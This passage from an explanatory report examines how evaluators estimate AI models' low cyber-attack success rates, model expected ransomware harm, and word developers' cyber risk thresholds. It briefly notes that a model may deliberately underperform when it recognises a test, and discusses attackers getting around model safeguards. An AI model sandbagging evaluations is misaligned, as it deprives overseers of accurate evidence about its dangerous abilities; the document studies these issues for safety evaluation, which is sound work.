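Each step multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/2 if the model's first output is used, 1/6 if the second is used and 1/12 if the third is used. The idea is that a model needing more help would be less likely to succeed alone. But even a step that the model always gets right halves the estimate, so a model that needed no help on a 20-step task would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

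### How far the estimates missed

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o but sometimes with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. They gave the model 100 full runs at each task to measure its real success rate. They also gave it 100 runs per milestone and three runs with expert help. The table shows half of the tasks.

| Task | Real success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
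|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program and using its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Following puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of a gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

On seven of the ten tasks, the success rate measured in 100 full runs was above the milestone method's 97.5% upper limit. Two of the seven exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The relative error was largest on the task with the lowest success rate, where the measured rate was 30 times the estimate. That task had 3 successes in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

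The milestone method failed mainly because models reached the answer by other routes. When Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, only one task fell outside the limits. A real attacker has no reason to follow the evaluator's route, and complicated targets can usually be attacked in several ways. A very low milestone estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, even if every stage had many runs.

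The expert method's estimates were too low on all ten tasks and barely distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could turn the method's scores into reliable success rates. Adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a message, lowers its score to that of a hard task but leaves the real success rate almost unchanged.

### When an attacker keeps partial progress

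A milestone test usually estimates the chance of success in one complete run, but many attackers can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk from repeated tries depends on how much progress a failure destroys. If p is the success rate at each of k stages and B is the number of tries, counting each try at a single stage, the chance of finishing is approximately:

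*B × p^k if every failure sends the attacker back to the start*

*(B × p)^k ÷ k! if the attacker keeps every completed stage*

These approximations hold when the chance of finishing is small. If an attack has four stages, each with a 1% success rate, and the attacker gets 100 tries, an attacker who has to start again after any failure has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing. An attacker who keeps completed stages has a 1.8% chance. Someone who still has a stolen password after a later step fails is closer to keeping completed stages, while someone the defenders have locked out is closer to starting again.

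Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a test by Phuong and colleagues in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many tries an attacker could make while the evaluator stayed 97.5% confident that the chance of finishing was 1% or less. The limit is 185 tries if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if the attacker keeps it. The same 40 failures can therefore be fairly reassuring or almost useless, depending on whether attackers keep their progress after failing.

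Both figures assume that a model must pass through the milestones to succeed, and that it does no better in a real attack than it does from the evaluator's prepared starting points. Højmark and colleagues found that models often take other routes, so even the estimate of 10 tries may be too high.

### Newer sampling methods

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods that scientists use to simulate rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of these methods to text. The model starts many responses to the same prompt, and each response has a weight. At intervals, the evaluator pauses the responses and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare outcome. The evaluator then copies promising responses in small groups, drops some responses from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so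 that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in the rare outcome.

Unlike milestones, the groups don't require a particular route. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator chooses the groups, although a poor choice makes it less precise. But they tested the method only on text responses. For a hacking task, an evaluator would also have to save and copy the state of the simulated network at every pause. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method that keeps only the samples scoring above a threshold, raises the threshold in stages, and multiplies together the shares that pass at each stage.

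Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by sampling from an altered model that produces it more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular output, each appearance of that output is counted as one thousandth of an appearance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the altered model by adjusting the original's internal weights. The paper tests this method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the set that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used to train the altered model.

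The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, estimates for the rarest events were off by at most a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a success rate is just above or just below break-even. The altered model may also concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the outcome and miss others, which usually makes the estimate too low.

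Yang and colleagues used only small models, the larger of which had about 2.6 billion parameters. Long runs would be harder because the correction multiplies together one ratio per token, so small errors accumulate. A cyber run can use 100 million tokens, and the method may not work at that length.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what will happen across many different requests from the few that came closest to succeeding. They studied attempts to obtain harmful information from Anthropic's models. Their method has four steps:

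1. Collect several hundred requests, and measure the probability that each one produces the harmful output.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in 10,000 or one in 90,000 to predict the most dangerous request in a set of that size.

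Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

The method relies on only ten requests, so an unusual one can change the forecast a lot. It also assumes that later requests resemble the earlier ones, but a real attacker would learn from failures and change approach. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had measured.

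For agents, the main obstacle is the first step, measuring the success rates. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific sentence directly from the model, which takes little compute and works even for tiny probabilities. An evaluator can't do this for a cyber attack, because too many different sequences of commands could succeed to count them all. Running 900 hacking tasks 100 times each would cost $900,000 at $10 a run, and most success rates below 1% would still be measured as zero.

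Other forecasts extrapolate to more attempts at the same tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by curve-fitting, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that a fixed number of runs per task can't determine the chance of success over a larger number of attempts, however many tasks the test includes. The forecast therefore depends partly on the curve the evaluator chose.

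Suppose a model has a 0.1% success rate on each of 50 tasks. With ten runs per task, there is a 61% chance that all 500 runs fail, which would make the tasks look impossible. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at any one of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Errors that extra runs don't correct

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a model succeeds in 10 of 200 runs, the interval is 2.4% to 9%. But in AISI's illustration, a larger token budget raises the success rate from 5% to 30%, so the true rate for a patient attacker could be far above that interval. Poor tools and safety refusals can also make a measured success rate too low.

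A model may also hold back when it recognises a test. In that case, 10,000 runs could all fail for the same reason, and the rule of three would give a false upper limit of 0.03%. Kaur recommends first trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the test detects it. This is a useful check on tools and budgets, but less useful against deliberate underperformance, because the known model may not hold back in the same way.

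Planted flaws and missing defenders, on the other hand, make success rates too high. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may also remember the solution to a published challenge from its training, or find it online. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking up the solution but takes away a tool that real attackers have. They illustrate the effect of missing defenders with malicious code that basic security software would stop. Such code could pass a test without that software but would probably do little harm on a monitored network.

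Similar runs also provide less information than their number suggests. Kaur calculates the effective number of runs by dividing the actual number by:

*1 + (m − 1) × r*

Here m is the number of runs in each group of similar runs, and r is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 4,300 runs provide about as much information as 1,265 independent ones. If all 4,300 fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 0.24% instead of 0.07%. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries 100 related approaches, adjusting each after seeing the last, has carried out one trial.

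A well-designed expert trial can provide more evidence than thousands of standard questions. Suppose experts would break through 90% of the time if a model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were acceptable. If an expert tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence, if a dangerous model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05% of the time.

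### What a test report should contain

Six figures would let readers judge most low success rates for themselves. The example in the table is invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 2,000, with 50 on each of 40 tasks |
| Number of successes | 3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.03% to 0.44% |
| Limit on each run | 50 million tokens |
| Total money spent | $20,000 |
| Results for each task | 3 of 50 on one task, 0 of 50 on each of the others |

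The average success rate is 0.15%, and a success cost about $6,700, but both figures are misleading for some attackers. All three successes came from one task, on which the model succeeded in 6% of runs, so an attacker with a similar target might need only about 17 attempts, at a cost of $170. The model failed all 50 runs on each of the other 39 tasks, but its true success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 5.8%. The interval applies to the average across these 40 tasks, and it would be too narrow for other tasks of the same kind because the successes were concentrated in one task.

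Developers often don't publish exactly how many trials they ran and how many had harmful outcomes. Kaur examined nine of their public documents and found only one result that included both numbers. In that result, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response at least once, but not the chance that a single try would produce one.

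AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and money, so that readers can tell a weak model from one whose limits were too tight. A report should also describe the tools, the defenders, any planted flaws and any safeguards the evaluators switched off.

Before testing, evaluators should decide the lowest success rate that would matter to the attacker they have in mind. Dividing three by that rate gives the number of runs that would all have to fail to rule it out. If evaluators can't do that many runs, Kaur recommends stating that a test without successes can't show the model to be safe in this respect, and naming the other evidence behind the decision.

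## From success rates to expected harm

A ransomware attack that succeeds against a small company brings the attackers about $165,000 on average but costs the victim about $815,000, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attackers' average takes into account the 70% of victims who don't pay. The victim's cost includes another $650,000 or so for lost business, staff time and repairs, which a victim can lose even without paying. A government deciding how much the attack matters should therefore use the victim's cost, even though a gang deciding whether to attack would use its own expected income.

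An attacker's earnings and a victim's losses can change by different amounts. If ransoms halved, the attackers would earn half as much per success, but the average cost to a victim would fall by only about 10%. A state that shuts down another country's power grid may earn nothing from it.

### Multiplying four factors

Quantitative risk models usually estimate the harm from one kind of attack as a product:

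*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

The ransomware figures come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It estimated that before attackers had useful AI, 10 groups of this kind each made 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of harm per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

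The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine uncertain steps, from getting into the network to encrypting the files, because the attackers must succeed at all of them. The researchers gave each step a chance of between 50% and 90%. If AI raised the chance of the hardest step from 50% to 75%, the chance of the whole attack would rise from 6.4% to 9.6%.

The researchers checked the result against known ransom payments. At $165,000 each, 128 successes would bring in about $21 million. The ten groups have about 100 of the trade's roughly 3,000 members, so at the same earnings per member the whole trade would make about $600 million. Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024, which is reasonably close. But this check can't confirm the success rate, because 400 attempts per group at 3.2% would bring in the same amount. It also doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most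 of the harm.

### What happens when AI changes a factor

The first row of the table uses SaferAI's estimates. The changes in the other rows are invented.

| Change | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $0.8m | $102m |
| Twice as many groups | 20 | 200 | 6.4% | $0.8m | $205m |
| Ten times the attempts | 10 | 2,000 | 6.4% | $0.8m | $1.02bn |
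| Twice the chance of success | 10 | 200 | 12.8% | $0.8m | $205m |
| Half as much harm again | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $1.2m | $154m |
| All four changes | 20 | 2,000 | 12.8% | $1.2m | $6.14bn |

If the number of attempts rises tenfold and the success rate stays at 6.4%, harm also rises tenfold. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate would miss this increase. If the AI were less skilled than the people it replaced and the rate fell to 3.2%, harm would still rise fivefold.

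This assumes that the gangs don't run out of vulnerable companies, and that each gang can handle 128 victims a year instead of 13. If either assumption fails, harm rises proportionally less than the number of attempts does.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's general method, which the cyber study applies. The researchers choose scenarios, break each one into the factors of the product, and estimate what those factors would be without AI. They then choose benchmarks, ask experts how AI with a given score on them would change each factor, and combine the answers.

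The cyber study has nine scenarios. It sorts attackers using RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale, which runs from OC1 to OC5.

| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Phishing that leads to invoice fraud |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; selling access to company networks |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading online services; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
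| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a mid-sized power company; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts, for example, how likely a gang is to get into the network using an AI model that can solve a given task but none harder. Asking about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that links test results to the chance of completing one step of an attack.

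Murray and colleagues count a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs therefore counts as unable to solve the task, although a gang that makes 200 attempts a year might find it very useful. The method multiplies by the number of attempts but discards most of the information about low success rates in tests.

Ranking the tasks causes another problem, because models don't solve them in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113, then treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

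### Human and simulated experts

Nine security experts made estimates for ransomware against small companies. For each factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers. This took so much time that the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

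To combine the estimates, a computer simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the human experts had assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on a method that gave much lower results than human experts did in the one scenario where the two could be compared.

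### How much harm, and how uncertain

In SaferAI's cyber study, AI from around October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where, according to the simulated experts, AI already helped attackers research victims and write personalized messages.

Expected harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But the researchers found that at least part of the apparent fall came from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

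The next table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small companies. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, AI of late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Harm per year, AI of late 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| Chance of success, AI that solves all the benchmark tasks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
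| Harm per year, AI that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million estimated without AI, although the two are close. The earlier figure comes from multiplying best guesses together, while this one is the most likely value in a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

For the AI of late 2025, the high estimate of harm is about 200 times the low one. The most likely estimate only about doubles for AI that solves every benchmark task. A regulator who wanted to keep this kind of harm below $500 million a year couldn't tell from these ranges whether either level of AI was acceptable.

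The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think comparisons can help set priorities. This is reasonable, because some errors cancel out in a comparison. If the estimates start from twice the true number of gangs, the estimated harm will be double what it should be both with and without AI, but the ratio between the two will still be correct.

### Which factors drove the increase

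The study assigns each factor a share of the total change in proportion to the logarithm of its multiplier. In the invented case with all four changes, the number of attackers doubled, attempts rose tenfold, the chance of success doubled and harm per success rose by half. Attempts would account for 56% of the change, attackers and the chance of success for 17% each, and harm per success for 10%.

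No factor consistently rose the most with AI across SaferAI's nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. The simulated experts expected attackers to hold back for fear of the police, or to lack the infrastructure for more attacks. In the scenario where ransomware gangs attack small companies, the most likely number of attempts per gang rose from 200 to 215 with the AI of late 2025, and to 250 with AI that solves every benchmark task. The number of gangs rose proportionally more, from 10 to 12 and then 18.

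The estimates for attempts may be too low. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to target 17 organisations in a month-long extortion campaign. At that rate, one person would attack about 200 organisations a year, as many as SaferAI estimated for a group of ten without AI. One case doesn't show what a typical gang will do, but a gang of ten with these tools could probably make more than the estimated 215 attempts.

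### Where AI saves the attacker work

Evidence from real attacks also points towards volume. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. They concluded that AI was giving attackers more speed and scale rather than radically new abilities.

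They use their framework to find where AI could reduce the resources an attacker needs. They divide an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final goal, and assess how much time, labour and knowledge each stage requires and how easily an attacker can repeat it on a larger scale. The stages that hold attackers back most are bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues report that the framework counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the attack.

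Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, of which 60 go into finding a flaw and 5 into writing a convincing email. If AI does 90% of the work on the email, the attack still takes 95.5 hours. If AI does 90% of the work of finding a flaw, the attack takes 46 hours, and the same people can make more than twice as many attempts. But even if finding flaws took no time, the other 40 hours would limit them to 2.5 times as many attempts. To make ten times as many, they would need AI to cut the total to 10 hours, so it would have to help with nearly every stage.

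Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack. They found that earlier tests had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected other stages, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. In March 2025 they reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 12 of the 50 challenges and succeeded in 16% of runs, and they judged it incapable of carrying out a whole attack. Those results are now out of date, since by 2026 leading models were completing attacks on entire simulated networks.

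SaferAI's researchers prefer estimating probabilities to estimating the resources an attack requires, because they find it hard to put time, money and knowledge on one scale and because probabilities suit more kinds of risk. They regard the two approaches as complementary. Attempts can become more frequent when they require fewer resources, while a more capable AI model can make each attempt more likely to succeed.

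### Updating an estimate with Bayesian networks

SaferAI calculates its results with a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and arrows connect it to the quantities it influences. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks more widely to decide when cyber risk becomes intolerable. They object to yes-or-no thresholds because these treat a model just below the line as safe. In a network, new evidence about one quantity changes estimates for all the quantities connected to it.

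Their case study on phishing covers how AI affects the realism and number of messages, the choice of victims and the infrastructure behind a campaign, as well as how AI helps defenders.

A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that criminals can use a new AI model to personalise messages cheaply. If they can, 3% of recipients will fall for a message, and otherwise 1% will. The expected success rate is 1.8%. Evaluators then run a test that has an 80% chance of a positive result if criminals can do this and a 10% chance if they can't. If the result is positive, the chance that criminals can do it rises to:

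*0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 84%*

The expected success rate rises to 2.7%. In a campaign of a million messages, that means about 9,000 more victims.

When data is scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating expert opinion as a certain number of observed cases. If experts expect a 5% success rate and their opinion counts as 20 cases, it contributes one success. If attackers then succeed in 4 of 30 real cases, the estimate becomes 5 out of 50, or 10%. The expert opinion matters less as the number of real cases grows.

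However, people must keep supplying evidence and revising the diagram as attacks change. The researchers acknowledge that there may be too little data to build a useful network, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats that help sell their products. They also point out that no calculation can decide how much risk a society should accept.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that such models turn guesses into precise-looking numbers. In SaferAI's cyber study, one of the nine experts apparently overlooked the starting figure, which assumed no AI, and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers reply that no data links benchmark scores directly to real attacks, and that nobody can run a controlled trial of a state's best hackers. They add that nuclear safety also relies on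 expert estimates, and that publishing the numbers lets critics see exactly where they disagree.

To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues also falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error doesn't show that the remaining estimates are right. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to disprove than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't rise, the model needs revising. But a prediction that ranges from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is hard to disprove.

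Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to attacks on live targets. SaferAI used Cybench even for ransom negotiations, which its tasks don't test, because it had no better benchmark. It asked experts to consider what else a model could probably do if it could solve a given task. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend even more on the experts' judgment.

Attackers also change their methods. The CL0P gang used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers accepted that risk models need constant updating. They also admitted that their scenarios favour familiar attacks, but argued that new kinds would make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, a period that is now ending.

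The cyber study leaves out defenders' use of AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt it faster. That may be true at first, but the omission could make later estimates much too high. If AI doubles the success rate of attacks and defenders then use it to stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the rate returns to where it started. The study also assumes that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. It suggests multiplying the estimate by the chance that they can, once safeguards become strong enough to matter.

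Other simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The experts estimated average harm, which is difficult when rare disasters account for much of the total. The method also leaves out the possibility that better success rates attract more attackers. Suppose there is an even chance of having either 10 gangs with a 5% success rate or 30 gangs with a 15% success rate. If each gang attacks once, the expected number of successes is 2.5, but multiplying the average number of gangs (20) by the average success rate (10%) gives only 2.

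### Who will use the AI, and for what

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators pay too much attention to what AI models can do. They want risk assessments to consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much harm it would help them cause. In their case study, language models usually complied with requests for help with attacks and gave moderately accurate answers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate because this help would give attackers a limited advantage. The models they tested are long outdated, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

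Suppose an AI tool lets a gang make ten times as many attempts. If one gang in ten adopts it, total attempts rise by 90%. A tool that only doubles a gang's attempts would raise the total slightly more if every gang used it. A capability test might rank the first tool as far more dangerous, even though a cheap, simple tool could do as much harm if enough gangs adopted it.

Swanda also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study, which answers part of this criticism by estimating the number of attackers, their attempts and the harm they do. But the study assumes every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, so it doesn't estimate adoption. Evaluators could estimate what share of attackers use a given tool and apply the tool's effects only to that share. Google's 12,000 cases would be a starting point, though they include only the attempts its analysts found.

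## Thresholds written for particular kinds of attacker

The success rate that makes a model dangerous depends on the attacker, but developers' thresholds don't set different rates for different attackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the cyber thresholds of six of its member companies. None of these thresholds includes a success rate or a cost.

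### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what they should be.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning fairly well-defended ones. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

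- It can find unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A model is rated Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment.

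The biology thresholds mostly specify a kind of person and the cyber thresholds a kind of target, but none of them gives a probability of success. If a model enabled one novice in a hundred to make a known weapon, reasonable readers could disagree about whether it had reached High. OpenAI does use numbers for AI self-improvement, where a model can reach Critical by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

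The table covers these four thresholds and the other companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Threshold | Actor | Success rate | Cost | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | None | None | "Many" systems |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novice | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Expert, or none if the model works alone | None | None | None |
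| Anthropic, cyber | None | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | None | None | None |
| Amazon, cyber | Moderately skilled person | None | None | None |
| Meta, cyber | None | "Reliable" exploitation | None | "Widespread" damage |
| Microsoft, cyber, Critical | Low-skilled person, or well-resourced expert | None | None | None |

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people attack and how often they succeed, so applying this capability threshold requires estimating risk.

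Anthropic's threshold in the table is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the following month. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new version sets a standard for the whole industry. Once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, its developer should be able to argue strongly that the risk of a catastrophe will not rise by much. Anthropic is aiming for this standard but doesn't commit to meeting it alone. Whatever its competitors do, it commits to keeping at least the set of safeguards it calls ASL-3 for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

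The Frontier Model Forum finds that most cyber thresholds require some version of one of two things: the model significantly helps people with little expertise, or it can carry out a whole attack without a person. Several require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum accepts that developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean.

It also notes that the frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. Such groups may gain less from AI at first and care more about international norms, but they could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical threshold is a partial exception because it refers to a well-resourced expert.

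Sorting attackers by skill doesn't separate those with thousands of targets from those with a single try. The Forum comes close to this point when it leaves open whether thresholds should count the combined effect of helping many novices or only help that lets one attacker do great damage.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, concludes that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, thinks the biology results show a slight decline on the tests for High and a small improvement on the tests for Critical, and doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology.

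Outside evidence on cybersecurity followed on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the Zero Energy tests. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal, and security experts had reviewed its design. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating because they show that the models can carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, which is the second of OpenAI's two conditions. AISI also saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its networks before.

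OpenAI had rated the older GPT-5.6 Sol High because it couldn't carry out such attacks on its own, which fits its failures on Zero Energy. But AISI didn't test GPT-6.2 Sol, so its results support only one of the two November ratings.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning in more detail for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Directed by experts, GPT-6 Astra also found unknown flaws in both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

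The Critical rating was thus compatible with a success rate of 39% on new flaws. The threshold doesn't specify whether 5% or 1% would also have been enough. It is worded in terms of what a model "can" do, and a model that succeeds once in 100 runs can exploit the flaw.

"Hardened" also has no agreed meaning. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but its standard for "hardened" may differ from OpenAI's. The Forum reports little consensus on what counts as best practice or state-of-the-art security.

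OpenAI does set some numbers in advance for its automated tests. These "indicative thresholds" are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. A group of OpenAI leaders then weighs the results alongside other evidence, such as expert testing, and makes a recommendation. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't give details of the tests. Outsiders therefore can't use it to check whether the chosen scores suit a criminal with thousands of targets or a spy with one target.

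### What the EU Code asks of evaluators

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the Code, shows what complying involves. Evaluators test each model against measurable risk tiers, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and leave a safety margin. Before release, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold.

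The last requirement suits low success rates well. If a developer accepts a 1% success rate because attackers would lose money at $10 a run, it should record the price per run at which they would start to profit. Anyone could then see when the reasoning no longer holds.

The document's second cyber tier closely follows OpenAI's High threshold but adds that the help must go to "small organizations". One of its examples is a model consistent enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. This example covers both scale and exposure but includes no numbers.

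OpenAI also gives figures for harm. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These figures have no probability attached, so they can't be used to judge whether a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is acceptable. They also apply to each incident separately. At the average cost per victim that SaferAI used, about $815,000, 2,000 separate ransomware attacks would cause $1.6 billion in losses, but none would come near the $1 billion limit.

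### Measuring ability or measuring risk

According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds, but connecting a test score to harm remains difficult. The Forum also discusses thresholds based on outcomes, such as a model taking over a well-protected corporate network, and on the amount of computing used in training, which are the easiest to measure and the least informative. It suggests using the amount of training computing to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing those models with a reference model.

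Supporters of capability thresholds can point out that a developer has to make its decision before release, when nobody has misused the model yet. Supporters of risk thresholds can reply that the same ability is harmless in one attacker's hands and disastrous in another's. But risk estimates such as SaferAI's are often too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

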